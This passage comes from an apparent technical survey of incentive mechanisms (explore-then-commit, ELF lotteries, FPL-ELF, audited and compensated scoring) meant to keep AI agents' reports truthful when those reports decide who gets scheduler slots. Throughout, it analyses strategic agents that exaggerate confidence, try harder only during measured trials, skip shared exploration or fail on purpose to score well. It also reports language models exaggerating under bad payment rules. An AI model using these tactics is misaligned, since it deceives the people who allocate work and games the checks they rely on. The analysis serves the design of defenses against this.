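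In the explore-then-commit variant, an agent that knows its values can state them once before the first round, and honesty is then exactly optimal for it. For an agent that reports its experience after each round, the expected gain from any strategy of lying is at most

10σ × √(log(sT)) × K^(1/3) × T^(2/3) + 4,

whatever the other agents do. Here s is the number of different allocations an agent can receive, and σ measures how noisy its experience is. The bound grows more slowly than T, so the average gain per round shrinks towards zero.

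Exact truthfulness is lost because honest reports are noisy. Suppose the slot is worth 0.50 to B, but B's experiences in the exploration rounds average 0.35. A then wins, although B could have had the slot for 0.40 and gained 0.10 per round by reporting better experiences than it had. An agent that states its value up front never faces this problem, because the scheduler doesn't have to estimate that value. For the others, the possible gain from misreporting depends on how wrong the scheduler's estimate of their value is, and each new exploration phase reduces that error.

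The guarantee is weak unless the number of rounds is very large. With one slot, three agents and experiences between 0 and 1, σ is at most 0.5. The bound then permits an average gain of about 2 per round over 1,000 rounds, which is more than the slot could ever be worth. It permits about 0.27 per round over a million rounds and 0.03 over a billion. Actual gains may be far smaller, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

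The optimistic variant has a weaker guarantee. Its bound is about 6n + 2 times as large for n agents, or about 20 times with three. It also holds only if the other agents are "stationary", meaning that each one's reports about a given allocation always come from the same distribution. An agent that always reports its experience plus 0.1 is stationary, but one that changes its reports in response to past prices is not. The condition is needed because a false report now affects who gets later slots, and therefore which later experiences the scheduler receives reports on. Honest reporting by all agents is still an approximate equilibrium, since honest agents are stationary.

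In return, the scheduler wastes less information. If it overestimates an honest agent's value, the agent can end the run with a loss, but the bound on that loss falls from about T^(2/3) to √T. In a simulation with ten agents, one item and 3,000 rounds, the optimistic variant had lower regret on every measure that Kandasamy and colleagues plotted. They recommend it where agents are unlikely to be very strategic, but they didn't search for profitable lies in the simulation.

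The usual argument against explore-then-commit is also weaker here. Kandasamy and colleagues measure the shortfall in total value, the agents' losses and the seller's losses, all relative to ideal VCG prices. They multiply the first by n and prove that the largest of the three is then at least of order T^(2/3) for some problem, even if every agent is honest. The difficulty comes from the prices, because each agent's price depends on how well the others would do without that agent. Using every round's reports therefore can't improve the overall rate, though it reduces some of the losses.

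### Trying hard only when it counts

Kandasamy and colleagues assume that agents can't control how well their allocations turn out. An AI agent often can, for instance by spending more computation on a task. This creates a problem even for a scheduler that measures every result itself.

Suppose C can raise its success rate from 0.50 to 0.80 by spending an extra 0.25 per round. It does so in its 30 trials, at a total cost of 7.5 units, and states its normal cost of 0.20. Its score is 0.60, so it beats B and receives 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 per slot. In the commit phase, it returns to normal effort and earns 0.10 per slot, or 91 units. The scheduler again loses 182 units of surplus, although every trial result was genuine. Paying C for its measured results in the commit phase would remove the gain, because C would then lose 0.20 per slot at normal effort and 0.15 at high effort.

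The trick requires C to know when the trials end, and explore-then-commit makes this obvious. Under a fixed rotation, each agent gets one slot in three until round 90, and then one agent gets every slot. The winner would soon notice this even if the scheduler kept its plan secret. To hide which rounds count, the scheduler would have to keep measuring at unpredictable times and let the results change the allocation, so it could not commit to one agent.

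### Hiding exploration among ordinary rounds

Participation is a separate problem when the scheduler can only recommend an option and the agents decide whether to try it. An agent that wants the best result for itself today has no reason to test something that looks worse, even if other agents would benefit from knowing the result.

*Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration* (Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis, 2015) solves this without payments. Agents arrive one at a time, receive a recommendation from a planner, choose an action and leave. Each agent knows the prior odds and how the planner makes its recommendations, but can't see what happened to earlier agents. The planner must ensure that the recommended action is always the agent's best choice given what that agent knows. It does so by hiding a few exploratory recommendations among many that are for the agent's benefit.

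Suppose agents choose between two tools. Tool 1 is worth 0.70 with probability 0.8 and 0.20 with probability 0.2, so it is worth 0.60 on average. A single use reveals which value it has. Tool 2 is worth 0.40 on average, and its value is independent of tool 1's. Left to themselves, all the agents would use tool 1, and nobody would find out how good tool 2 is.

The planner recommends tool 1 to the first ten agents and learns its value. It then divides later arrivals into groups of ten. In each group, it recommends tool 2 to one agent picked at random and recommends to the other nine whichever tool now looks better.

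| Tool 1's value | Probability | Who in the group hears "use tool 2" | Average gain from following it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.2 | All ten | 0.20 |
| 0.70 | 0.8 | One in ten | −0.30 |

An agent that hears "use tool 2" can't tell which row it is in. The first row adds 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.040 to its expected gain, and the second subtracts 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.024, so it does better to follow the recommendation. The recommendation raises the probability that tool 1 is the bad one from 20 to 71 per cent. With groups of six, the agent would be indifferent, and with groups of five it would refuse. If the planner announced which agent was exploring, that agent would expect 0.40 from tool 2 and 0.60 from tool 1, so it would use tool 1.

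The method works only if tool 1 might turn out worse than tool 2's average. If tool 1 were worth either 0.70 or 0.50, no recommendation of tool 2 would be credible. Mansour and colleagues show that where exploration is possible, it can be adaptive and achieve regret of about √T, plus a constant that depends on the prior. That constant can be huge, and in some cases it grows exponentially with the number of options.

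The planner also needs to know something about the agents' beliefs, and those beliefs must be compatible with its own. *Prior-Agnostic Incentive-Compatible Exploration* (Ramalingam, Bastani and Roth, 2026) removes this requirement by assuming that agents are unsure of their place in the queue. It uses swap regret, which is the most that an algorithm could have gained by consistently replacing one recommendation with another, such as using tool 1 every time it recommended tool 2. If swap regret is low over a stretch of rounds, and an agent thinks it could be anywhere in that stretch, the agent can expect to gain little by disobeying.

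Following the recommendations is therefore an approximate equilibrium, even if the agents disagree about the tools and the planner doesn't know their beliefs. The agents' uncertainty about their positions in the queue must span well over √T places. In a queue of a million, √T is 1,000, so an agent may know its position to within several thousand places, but not much more precisely.

Each agent must also believe that every option has some chance α of being the best by some margin Δ, and that values change slowly if at all. The guarantee weakens when α and Δ are small, because an algorithm can have low average regret and still give bad advice on the rare occasions when it recommends a particular tool. If α and Δ are both 0.1, the average regret per round must be well below their product, 0.01, for the guarantee to be useful.

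Explore-then-commit does badly by this standard when its trials all come at the start. Its regret may be low over the whole run, but it is high during the trials, so an agent that knows it has arrived early has good reason to ignore the recommendation. Spreading the same trials across the run would make it easier to get agents to participate, but the scheduler would have to wait longer before it could commit.

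In both papers, agents act once and leave. An agent that will compete for later slots may be glad to take part in a trial because it wants to be chosen. Hiding the trials from such an agent serves a different purpose, which is to stop it from performing well only while the scheduler is measuring it.

### Agents that skip their share of the trials

Agents can also join a shared learning effort without doing their share of the experimenting. Suppose several agents are learning which actions work best on the same kind of task, and they pool what they learn. Each would prefer to use the action that already looks best and let the others experiment. *Collaborative Learning under Strategic Behavior* (Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a penalty for this. A coordinator periodically collects each agent's estimates but doesn't see the agent's actions or their results.

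The coordinator can still use statistics to detect when an agent skips its exploration. The prescribed exploration plan is predictable, so the coordinator can calculate how precise an honest agent's estimate should be. It compares each agent's estimate with one based on the other agents' newest data, which the agent hasn't yet seen. It then scales the difference to get z, whose components each have a variance of exactly 1 if everyone is honest. If an agent skipped its exploration, its estimate is noisier, and at least one component of its z has a variance above 1.

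For each component of z, the penalty is

√(2πz²) × exp(z²/2) / (z² + 1)^(1+c) − 1/c,

where c is a positive constant, and the agent pays the average over the components. The exponential term grows exactly as fast as the normal distribution's tail shrinks when the variance is 1, so an honest agent's expected penalty is finite. With any larger variance, the tail shrinks too slowly and the expected penalty is infinite. Exploring as instructed and reporting the true estimate is therefore an equilibrium. With M agents, each one's regret is then lower by a factor of about √M than if it had worked alone, which is as good as cooperation among selfless agents could achieve.

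An infinite expected penalty is hard to enforce. With c = 1 and a single component, an agent pays about 6 units when z is 3, about 5,000 when it is 5 and about 720,000 when it is 6. Slight shirking is deterred by huge fines that are almost never imposed. If the coordinator can't collect more than an agent owns, the expected penalty becomes finite, and an agent may gain by skipping only a little of its work.

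The experiments show a similar weakness. In a test based on film ratings, an agent that never explored had lower regret than the honest ones, but its penalties more than cancelled the advantage. Krishnamurthy and colleagues then varied how much of its share of the exploration the free-rider did. The penalty was heavy up to about 75 per cent, but from 90 per cent it no longer reliably separated the free-rider from an honest agent. The scheme also requires an estimate of how noisy the results are. It tolerated noise 20 per cent above the assumed level, but at 50 per cent above, honest agents incurred large penalties too.

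The model permits only lies in which an agent adds a fixed amount to its estimate, whatever its data. The proof doesn't cover an agent that invents a plausible estimate or adjusts its lie to what it has seen. The comparison also requires all the agents to face the same problem with the same true answer. The comparison could help a scheduler find out which tool works best for everyone, but it couldn't verify C's claimed success rate, because A's and B's results don't show how often C succeeds.

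Comparing agents cannot expose an error that they all share. For a single round of reporting, Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that no agent skips exploration in equilibrium, but agents that all shift their estimates by the same amount may still be in equilibrium. Independent agents would have to coordinate to shift their estimates equally, but copies of the same language model might share a bias without coordinating.

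## Can forecasts stay truthful when past accuracy decides who is chosen?

Agents can still forecast honestly when their forecasts affect who gets later slots, if the scheduler checks each forecast against an outcome it measures itself and converts accuracy into slots in the right way. Suppose a scheduler needs an early estimate of whether each new software patch will pass its tests. In each round, it pays one of three agents to study a patch and state a probability, and then it runs the tests. Each agent wants as many slots as possible, and the scheduler aims to give them to the best forecaster.

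The scheduler could score every forecast with a proper scoring rule and always choose the agent with the best total. An honest forecast maximizes an agent's expected score, but not necessarily its chance of having the best total.

### Why the best score rewards extreme forecasts

Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give an example that can be applied to two agents forecasting whether a patch will pass. The agent with the better score wins the next slot. The first agent reports a 0.9 chance, while the second believes the chance is 0.8. If the second agent reports 0.8, it wins only if the patch fails, so it expects to win 20 per cent of the time. If it reports 0.95, it wins whenever the patch passes, so it expects to win 80 per cent of the time. Reporting 0.95 instead of 0.8 raises its expected Brier loss (squared error) only from 0.16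 to 0.18.

Exaggerating like this would hurt an agent whose reward was its score, but it helps an agent that has to come first, because a bold forecast beats the others more often even though it scores worse on average. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an event has a true probability of 0.5. Alice reports 0.5, Bob 0.9 and Charlie 0.1. Alice is by far the best forecaster, but she can't win, because Bob beats her if the event happens and Charlie beats her if it doesn't. If she reported 0 or 1, she would win half the time.

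*Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* (2026) proves that, with enough competitors, forecasters report only 0 or 1 in every equilibrium where they don't randomize. The winner is the forecaster that guessed the outcomes correctly, so its forecasts reveal little about the real odds.

People do forecast strategically. Witkowski and colleagues quote the winner of a 2017 basketball forecasting contest on the platform Kaggle, who modelled what the other competitors were likely to submit and then searched for the entry with the best chance of winning a prize.

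A language model can benefit from the same effect without acting strategically. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that many questions in a test may depend on one event, such as the 2024 US election. A good forecaster averages over both possible results, but a model that treats one result as certain will do extremely well if that result occurs. Anyone who tests many models and keeps the top scorer will therefore tend to pick an overconfident one.

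Witkowski and colleagues prove that no deterministic rule can make honesty the only best strategy. With one patch and the other agents' reports fixed, a forecast can lead to only four results: the agent always wins, never wins, wins only if the patch passes, or wins only if it fails. There are infinitely many possible forecasts, so many of them must lead to the same result, and an agent has no reason to prefer the honest one. To make honesty the only best strategy, the scheduler has to choose partly at random.

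### Turning scores into lottery odds

Witkowski and colleagues' solution for a single event is a lottery called ELF. Scores run from 0 to 1, and each of n agents wins with probability

1/n + (1/n) × (its own score − the average score of the others).

These probabilities always add up to 1. An agent's forecast affects only its own score in the formula, so the forecast with the best average score also gives it the best chance of winning. In the example with reports of 0.8 and 0.9, the honest agent wins with probability 0.505, and reporting 0.95 would lower that to 0.494. Dividing each agent's score by the total of all the scores would distort the incentive, because the total depends on the outcome.

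A scheduler with a record of many forecasts can pick one past event at random and run the lottery on that event alone. Honesty is then optimal however the events are related, but none of the n agents has more than a 2/n chance of winning, so when n is large even a perfect forecaster will usually lose. Another method, I-ELF, runs a separate lottery for each event, awards one point per lottery, and chooses the agent with the most points. If the events are independent, the probability that the most accurate agent wins approaches 1 as the number of events grows.

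I-ELF needs a lot of data because, with n agents, even a perfect forecaster wins each point with probability at most 2/n. Frongillo and colleagues prove that (5(n − 1)/ε²) × ln(4(n − 1)/δ) events are enough to choose an agent whose accuracy is within ε of the best, with probability 1 − δ. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 5,000 events with three agents and 440,000 with a hundred.

Witkowski and colleagues suggest using the same method to hire a forecaster for future events, which is a form of explore-then-commit. The scheduler would collect forecasts from every agent during the trials, draw the lotteries once at the end, and use the winner from then on. Honesty would still be the best strategy during the trials, even though those forecasts would decide which agent is chosen. Forecasts made after the choice would affect nothing, so the winner would have no incentive either to lie or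 to be accurate.

### From one choice to a choice in every round

A scheduler that keeps learning chooses again in every round, so agents may sacrifice one round to gain in others. Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017) introduced the first model of this kind in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*. Their agents want a high weight in an algorithm that combines everyone's predictions. After each round, the standard algorithm multiplies an agent's weight by 1 − η × loss, where η is a small learning rate. An agent maximizes its expected weight by being honest under the Brier loss, but under the absolute loss |r − y|, an agent that believes the probability is 0.49 does best to report 0. Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove that, under mild conditions, no algorithm can make the average regret per round vanish when agents are selfish and regret is measured by absolute loss.

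An agent's chance of selection depends on the other agents' weights as well as its own. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, therefore assumed that agents care about their share of the total weight. Their algorithms borrow from betting schemes in which agents stake money on their forecasts, and myopic agents do best under them by reporting truthfully. One of the algorithms, WSU-UX, is for a scheduler that receives a forecast only from the agent it chooses, and its regret is at most of order T^(2/3) over T rounds. Mortazavi, Lin and Mehta (2024), in *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning*, later constructed cases in which its regret is that high.

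Frongillo and colleagues extended the guarantee to agents that look ahead, but only approximately. Their scheduler chooses each agent with a probability proportional to exp(η × its total score). Whatever the other agents report, any forecast more than 4η from an agent's belief is worse for that agent than some alternative. For three agents and 1,000 rounds, the recommended η is about 0.01, so a rational agent would misreport by at most about 0.04. For a million rounds, the limit on misreporting falls to 0.0013. With n agents and T rounds, regret is at most 2√(10T ln n), or about 6,600 for three agents over a million rounds.

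This level of honesty might be enough for most schedulers. However, the method needs every agent's forecast in every round, and agents may still put effort into modelling their rivals to gain a tiny advantage. Frongillo and colleagues suggest a smaller η to discourage this, but then the scheduler needs more data to find the best forecaster.

### Choosing the agent with the fewest penalty points

Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi achieve exact truthfulness for agents that look ahead in *No-regret incentive-compatible online learning under exact truthfulness with non-myopic experts*. Their algorithm FPL-ELF runs a variant of I-ELF again in every round, with penalty points instead of prizes:

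1. Choose the agent with the fewest penalty points. Tiny random numbers break ties.
2. Collect a forecast from every agent, observe the outcome, and record each agent's loss on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. Erase all the points. For each round so far, draw one agent at random as the "candidate" and give it a penalty point with probability 1/2 + loss/4, using its loss in that round.
4. Add up the new points and go back to step 1.

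To see why honesty is optimal, take an agent that is about to make a forecast, and pick any later round in which it would like the slot. Its forecast matters only if the redraw makes it the candidate for the current round, which happens with probability 1/N when there are N agents. Let c₀ be its chance of getting the later slot if nobody receives a point for the current round, and c₁ its chance if it receives that point itself. With L as its expected loss, the only part of its overall chance that depends on its forecast is

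−(c₀ − c₁) × (1/N) × (1/2 + L/4).

An extra point can only hurt, so c₀ is larger than c₁, and the agent does best by minimizing L. Under a proper score such as Brier, it does this by reporting its belief. The same argument applies to every later round, so it covers a myopic agent, an agent that cares only about the last round, and any agent in between.

The redrawing in step 3 keeps c₀ strictly above c₁. If points were permanent, an agent five points behind shortly before the end would know that one more point couldn't change the outcome, and it would have no reason to be honest. Because the scheduler redraws every point, any ranking of the agents is still possible at each choice, so a single point could always decide who is chosen. Witkowski and colleagues handle this problem in a one-off competition by collecting all the forecasts before drawing any lottery.

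Each round can have only one candidate for a point. Komiyama and colleagues show that drawing points separately for each agent would make better use of the data but give agents a reason to misreport. Suppose an agent thinks a patch has an even chance of passing, and its only rival has reported 1. If the patch fails, the rival will probably get a point, and the agent wants to avoid getting one too. It can reduce that risk by reporting less than 0.5. With a single candidate, two agents never receive points for the same round, so the agent gains nothing by hedging against its rival's result.

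Giving out penalties instead of prizes makes the choice more stable. The leading agent loses its lead only if it receives a penalty, whereas with prizes, any rival that wins one could overtake it. Komiyama and colleagues use this stability to prove that regret is at most of order √(TN) log T. An algorithm that could assume honesty would achieve √(T log N), so ensuring truthfulness adds little regret with three agents but a substantial amount with hundreds.

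### When the scheduler hears only the agent it chooses

FPL-ELF still needs a forecast from every agent in every round, and the scheduler in the patch example pays for only one. For this case, Komiyama and colleagues designed FPL-ELF-ε, which decides at random before each round whether to explore:

- With probability ε, the scheduler explores. It picks an agent at random, hears its forecast, observes the outcome and records the loss.
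- Otherwise, it exploits. It redraws the penalty points for all past exploration rounds, where the candidate is always the agent it picked at the time, and chooses the agent with the fewest points. It never uses the result of an exploitation round in later choices.

Like explore-then-commit, this algorithm learns only from rounds it assigns without regard to reports. But it spreads those rounds across the run, so its choices keep improving. The recommended ε is (N/T)^(1/3). With three agents (N) and 1,000 rounds (T), that gives about 144 exploration rounds, close to the 145 trial rounds from Chen and colleagues' formula.

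Regret is at most of order T^(2/3) N^(1/3), apart from a logarithmic factor. Ignoring that factor and constants, the bound is about 14,400 over a million rounds with three agents, compared with 1,700 for FPL-ELF. Komiyama and colleagues believe that no truthful mechanism can improve on T^(2/3), but they haven't proved it, and the lower bound for truthful auctions covers a different problem. If the scheduler can get a second forecast in each round from an agent picked at random, it can reduce regret to roughly √(TN).

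The scheduler must not reveal the type of the current round. An agent that knew it was in an exploitation round would be indifferent between honesty and lying, because its forecast could not affect later choices. Agents may know the types of all past rounds without harm. Under random exploration, unlike explore-then-commit, even a forecast late in the run might affect later choices.

### What a lie costs

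Suppose an agent believes that a patch will pass with probability 0.7 but reports 0.9. Its expected Brier loss rises from 0.21 to 0.25. If it is the candidate for that round, its chance of a penalty point rises from 0.5 + 0.21/4 = 0.5525 to 0.5 + 0.25/4 = 0.5625, which adds one point per hundred such draws on average.

A habit of lying is more expensive. Suppose that one of three equally able agents exaggerates by 0.2 every time, the other two are honest, and the scheduler has explored each of them equally often. A normal approximation gives the liar's chance of selection in the last exploitation rounds:

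| Length of run | Exploration rounds per agent | Liar's expected extra points | Chance of selection if honest | Chance of selection if lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 48 | 0.5 | 33% | 29% |
| 1,000,000 | 4,800 | 48 | 33% | 6% |

The penalty is weak in the short run because points are awarded randomly. Two equally accurate agents with 48 draws each can easily end up five points apart by luck. An agent that the scheduler happens to explore more often also collects more points, since each exploration round has a better than even chance of earning one. Both kinds of luck matter less as the record grows.

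An agent loses very little by lying once, even early in the run. In a 1,000-round run, a lie in an early exploration round loses the agent about one later slot. Only about one forecast in seven counts at that rate of exploration, so the expected loss is about a seventh of a slot. In a million-round run, an agent that wins nearly every exploitation round knows that only about one in 200 of its forecasts will count. Honesty is the agent's only optimal strategy in theory, but in practice an agent that is slightly careless, or has any other reason to lie, may not notice such a small loss.

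### When honesty stops being optimal

Komiyama and colleagues adopt belief independence, a condition from Witkowski and colleagues. Each agent must believe that the outcome and the other agents' forecasts in one round are uninformative about those in any other round, though it may think that its rivals are better forecasters.

Suppose an agent thinks a patch has a 50% chance of passing, and its only rival relies on a new analysis tool that predicts a pass. If the patch passes, the tool works, and the rival will be almost unbeatable from then on. If it fails, the tool is no better than the agent's own methods, and the two will compete closely for every later slot. A penalty point for this round would therefore affect the agent's chances of being chosen mainly if the patch fails, so the agent has an incentive to report a probability close to 0 instead of 0.5.

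Agents that work on the same software could easily have such beliefs, because one faulty component can make many patches fail together. The version of ELF that picks one past event at random still gives agents an incentive to report truthfully in that case, but the scheduler can't use it to settle on the best agent.

The agents must also be unable to influence the outcomes. This assumption is reasonable if they forecast how someone else's patch will do. If the scheduler asks each agent to forecast its own success, the lottery favours agents whose results are predictable, even if they are poor workers. An honest agent that succeeds with probability q has an expected Brier loss of q(1 − q), which is 0.21 for A, 0.24 for B and 0.25 for C in the running example. The lottery would favour A, although B produces more surplus. It would favour an agent that always fails, and forecasts that it will,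 over all three. A capable agent could even report 0 and then fail on purpose to get a perfect score. Because the method finds the most accurate forecaster, a scheduler can rely on it to find the best worker only if the job is forecasting.

Truthfulness also depends on the order of events within a round. FPL-ELF-ε chooses an agent before hearing its forecast, so the forecast can affect only later slots. If the scheduler collected forecasts first and gave the slot to the most confident agent, an agent could win a whole slot immediately by exaggerating, as happened in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, and lose an expected seventh of a slot later.

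Any other benefit from a forecast can outweigh such a small penalty. Roughgarden and Schrijvers mention weather forecasters who report a 25 per cent chance of rain when they believe it is 5 per cent, because people dislike being surprised by rain. A coding agent might similarly misreport its forecasts if its operator prefers good news.

Impatience alone doesn't break the guarantee, because honesty is optimal however an agent weighs later slots against earlier ones. But the proof assumes that the scheduler learns each outcome before the next round. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, study forecasts of when an event will happen, such as the start of a recession, that are scored only after the event. They show that forecasters who prefer earlier rewards then have an incentive to misreport, and find strong evidence of this in data from a forecasting tournament.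 Such forecasts probably overstate the chance that the event will happen early. A scheduler could create the same incentive if it asked agents when a long job would finish and scored them only after it finished.

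## What can keep reports truthful when they decide allocation directly?

The forecasting lotteries work because the scheduler chooses an agent before it hears that agent's forecast. This order is no use when the important information concerns the current task. If three agents have each drafted a fix for the same bug, their past records don't reveal which draft is best today, so the scheduler has to ask first and choose afterwards. It can then deal with exaggeration in several ways, which make different demands:

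| Remedy | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Take back the benefit of being chosen, and score audited results | Payments, audits of rejected answers, and the exact value of being chosen |
| Raise the bar to allow for exaggeration | A good estimate of that value, and agents that exaggerate whenever it pays |
| Choose partly at random | Some deliberately bad choices, and occasional large payments |
| Share the resource without payments | Agents with limited needs, or a very long run |

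### Compensation and audits

Zhou and colleagues designed Audited Pivot Scoring for a scheduler that can both pay and charge agents. Each agent first produces an answer and then reports the probability that it is right. The scheduler gives the available slots to the agents with the highest reports. As before, b is what a slot is worth to an agent, w is the weight on accuracy and q is the agent's belief. With a single slot, the payment has four parts:

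1. The scheduler takes b back from the agent that gets the slot, so winning is worth nothing in itself.
2. It audits each answer with a fixed probability ε, including answers it didn't use. An audited agent receives its Brier score, multiplied by w and divided by ε. The division makes up for the rounds without an audit, so the average payment is the same as if the scheduler audited everything.
3. If an audit shows that the winner's answer was right, the winner also receives 1/ε. On average, this is worth q.
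4. The winner pays for displacing the others, as it would under VCG. With one slot, the charge equals the highest rival report.

The first two parts alone make up compensated proper scoring, Boutilier's remedy. They are enough to make honesty optimal, because the agent's payoff then depends only on its accuracy. The other two parts add a penalty for taking the slot from a better candidate.

Suppose an agent believes its answer has a 0.55 chance of being right, and its best rival reports 0.60. The agent could win by reporting 0.61. With w at 1, compensated scoring deters this with an expected loss of only 0.06² = 0.0036. Under Audited Pivot Scoring, the agent would also receive an average of 0.55 for its answer and pay 0.60 for displacing the rival, which brings the expected loss to 0.0536. An agent with a belief of 0.70 would win by reporting honestly and gain an average of 0.10 after paying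 for the displacement.

Zhou and colleagues prove that the honest report is the only one that maximizes an agent's expected payoff, whatever the agent believes and whatever the others report. Misreporting by d lowers the expected payoff by at least w × d². The proof starts with the payoff without the Brier score, which is q minus the best rival report if the agent wins and zero if it loses. An honest report wins exactly when this difference is positive, so no other report can do better, but many do equally well. In one test case, an agent with a belief of 0.165 could have reported anything from 0.01 to 0.36 with the same result. Adding the Brier score makes the honest report strictly better than the rest.

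The theorem assumes that agents are myopic. It applies the mechanism to each round separately, and b has to include everything an agent gains by winning. If winning also improves an agent's record and brings it more slots next month, b is too low and the agent again has a reason to exaggerate. A scheduler that commits after one report would have to take back the value of the whole commit phase, which it could do only if it knew how much the agent valued later slots.

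The scheduler also has to pay a lot for honest reports. An honest agent's expected Brier score is 1 − q(1 − q), which is at least 0.75. With six agents and w at 1, the scheduler therefore pays at least 4.5 units per round for accuracy on average, but takes back only 2 units if two agents each gain 1 from being chosen. It could subtract a constant from every score without changing the incentives, but agents that expected to lose money might leave. Zhou and colleagues don't address how to balance the budget or what happens if agents collude.

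Rare audits save work but make payments erratic. When each answer had a 10 per cent chance of being audited, the variance of payments was 15 times as high as under full auditing in one test environment and 30 times as high in the other. In more than half of the rounds, nobody was audited. The theorem covers only agents that are indifferent to the risk of such variation in payments.

### Do models respond to compensation?

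In the experiment described earlier, models had to judge the payoffs unaided. Zhou and colleagues repeated it with a tool that listed the expected payoff of every permitted report. The tool didn't point out the best report, and the model still chose which one to submit.

| Payment rule | Agents below the cutoff that crossed it | Average distance from initial belief | Queries with the same allocation as under honest reports |
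|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score without compensation | 75.3% | 0.325 | 0.0% |
| Compensated scoring | 2.1% | 0.007 | 92.5% |
| Audited Pivot Scoring | 0.8% | 0.014 | 85.5% |

Both forms of compensation nearly eliminated exaggeration. Compensated scoring, the simpler of the two, did better on two of the three measures, perhaps because its payoffs are easier to follow. Models chose the report with the highest payoff 93.7 per cent of the time under compensated scoring and 86.7 per cent under Audited Pivot Scoring.

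Without compensation, the tool seems to have made agents more likely to exaggerate. Three quarters of the eligible agents crossed the cutoff with it, compared with about half without it. Some of the earlier restraint may have come from misjudging the payoffs. If so, an agent that calculates better will exaggerate more under a bad rule. The researchers didn't test either compensated rule without the tool, so the results don't show whether models would respond to compensation unaided.

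In further replays, a program picked each agent's report to maximize that agent's expected payoff. The resulting allocation never matched the one honest reports would produce when a Brier score was used alone, but with Audited Pivot Scoring it matched on 99.2 per cent of the web queries and in all 50 incidents of a second task, in which specialist agents diagnosed database faults. The share of database incidents that met the benchmark's standard for success rose from 62.7 to 90.7 per cent. Because a program chose the reports, these replays test the payment rule and not the models' behaviour.

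In the replays, compensated scoring worked as well as Audited Pivot Scoring when the program calculated payoffs exactly. When the researchers added random errors of about 0.05 to the calculations, compensated scoring produced a wrong allocation in 18.6 per cent of cases, compared with 11.2 per cent for Audited Pivot Scoring. Giving accuracy eight times the weight made compensated scoring about as robust, but that also multiplies the variance of the accuracy payments by 64.

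An error in b did far more damage. When agents valued selection 5 per cent more or less than the scheduler assumed, Audited Pivot Scoring reproduced the honest allocation in only 46.5 per cent of cases, and compensated scoring in about 15 per cent. Suppose there is one slot and both b and w are 1. If the scheduler underestimates the benefit by 5 per cent, an agent still gains 0.05 by winning. Under compensated scoring, an agent up to 0.22 (√0.05) below the cutoff would therefore exaggerate. Under Audited Pivot Scoring, only an agent within about 0.05 of the cutoff would. If the scheduler instead overestimates the benefit, it takes back too much, and agents just above the cutoff understate their confidence to avoid being chosen.

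The scheduler can plausibly know b to within 5 per cent when it issues the benefit itself, such as a quota of future queries. This is much less plausible when the agent's operator has its own reasons to want the work.

### Setting a higher bar

Some schedulers can't charge agents. A model's training may already have fixed how much weight it gives to accuracy and to permission to act, leaving the scheduler to decide only which reports to approve. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) show in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* that such a scheduler can still make the right decisions by raising its approval threshold to allow for the exaggeration it should expect.

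Suppose approving an agent is worthwhile only if its chance of success is at least 0.60. The agent values approval at 0.04 and is also scored for accuracy with a Brier score that has a weight of 1. If the scheduler approved every report of 0.60 or more, any agent with a belief above 0.40 would be approved, because overstating by less than 0.20 lowers its expected score by less than 0.04. The scheduler should instead approve only reports of at least 0.80, so that an agent at the break-even belief of 0.60 would lose exactly the value of approval by overstating enough to get it.

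| Agent's belief | Expected loss from reporting 0.80 | Best report | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.0900 | 0.50 | Refused |
| 0.59 | 0.0441 | 0.59 | Refused |
| 0.61 | 0.0361 | 0.80 | Approved |
| 0.75 | 0.0025 | 0.80 | Approved |
| 0.90 | 0.0100 | 0.90 | Approved |

With a Brier score, the bar is the break-even belief plus √(b/w). Lovén and Tarkoma prove that a bar set this way sorts agents perfectly under any strictly proper scoring rule, provided such a bar exists. The scheduler doesn't need to know how many good and bad agents there are, because the bar depends only on what an agent at the break-even point would do.

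The bar doesn't have to be a sudden cutoff either. In this example, the probability of approval could rise linearly from 0 at a report of 0.70 to 1 at a report of 0.80, and the same agents would be approved. A gentler slope would fail, because some agents just above the break-even point would choose reports too low to guarantee approval.

This method tolerates small errors in b better than compensation does. If approval were really worth 0.042, agents with beliefs above 0.595 would pass instead of those above 0.600. But its task is also easier, because it only decides whether each agent is good enough, whereas Zhou and colleagues' scheduler has to rank agents that compete for limited places. The bar would rank them poorly, because every agent with a belief between 0.60 and 0.80 submits the same report.

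The scheduler refuses an honest agent that reports its belief of 0.70, even though the agent deserves approval. The model assumes that every agent exaggerates whenever this pays, but the language model in *The Confidence Game* passed up more than a quarter of the bluffs that theory predicted. When some agents are honest and others are strategic, no single approval threshold is right for both.

Lovén and Tarkoma show that, without charges, any approval rule that sorts strategic agents perfectly gives some of them a reason to misreport. Charging exactly b for approval would restore honest reports, as compensation does, but wouldn't improve decisions where a suitable bar already exists. The charge is therefore useful mainly when someone else will use the reported probabilities.

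A long commitment can make it impossible to set a bar that works. An agent at the break-even point of 0.60 loses at most (1 − 0.60)² = 0.16 by claiming certainty. If approval is worth more than that, even requiring a report of 1 doesn't separate good agents from bad. At 0.001 per slot, this happens when one approval covers more than 160 slots. For 900 slots, approval is worth 0.9, and every agent with a belief above about 0.05 would rather claim certainty than be refused.

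The scheduler can avoid this problem by approving less often. If it approves only reports of 1, each with probability 0.16/0.9 (about 18 per cent), an agent at the break-even point is again indifferent and the right agents claim certainty. However, good agents then get the work less than one time in five. Another option is the logarithmic score, which pays the logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to what actually happened. Its penalty for a confident mistake has no upper limit, so a bar always exists. For an approval worth 0.9, the bar would be about 0.98.

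The scheduler must also know how the agent weighs approval against accuracy, which depends on the agent's training. The model covers a single interaction, and Lovén and Tarkoma leave open how much the threat of withdrawing approval later would change the result.

### Giving every option a chance

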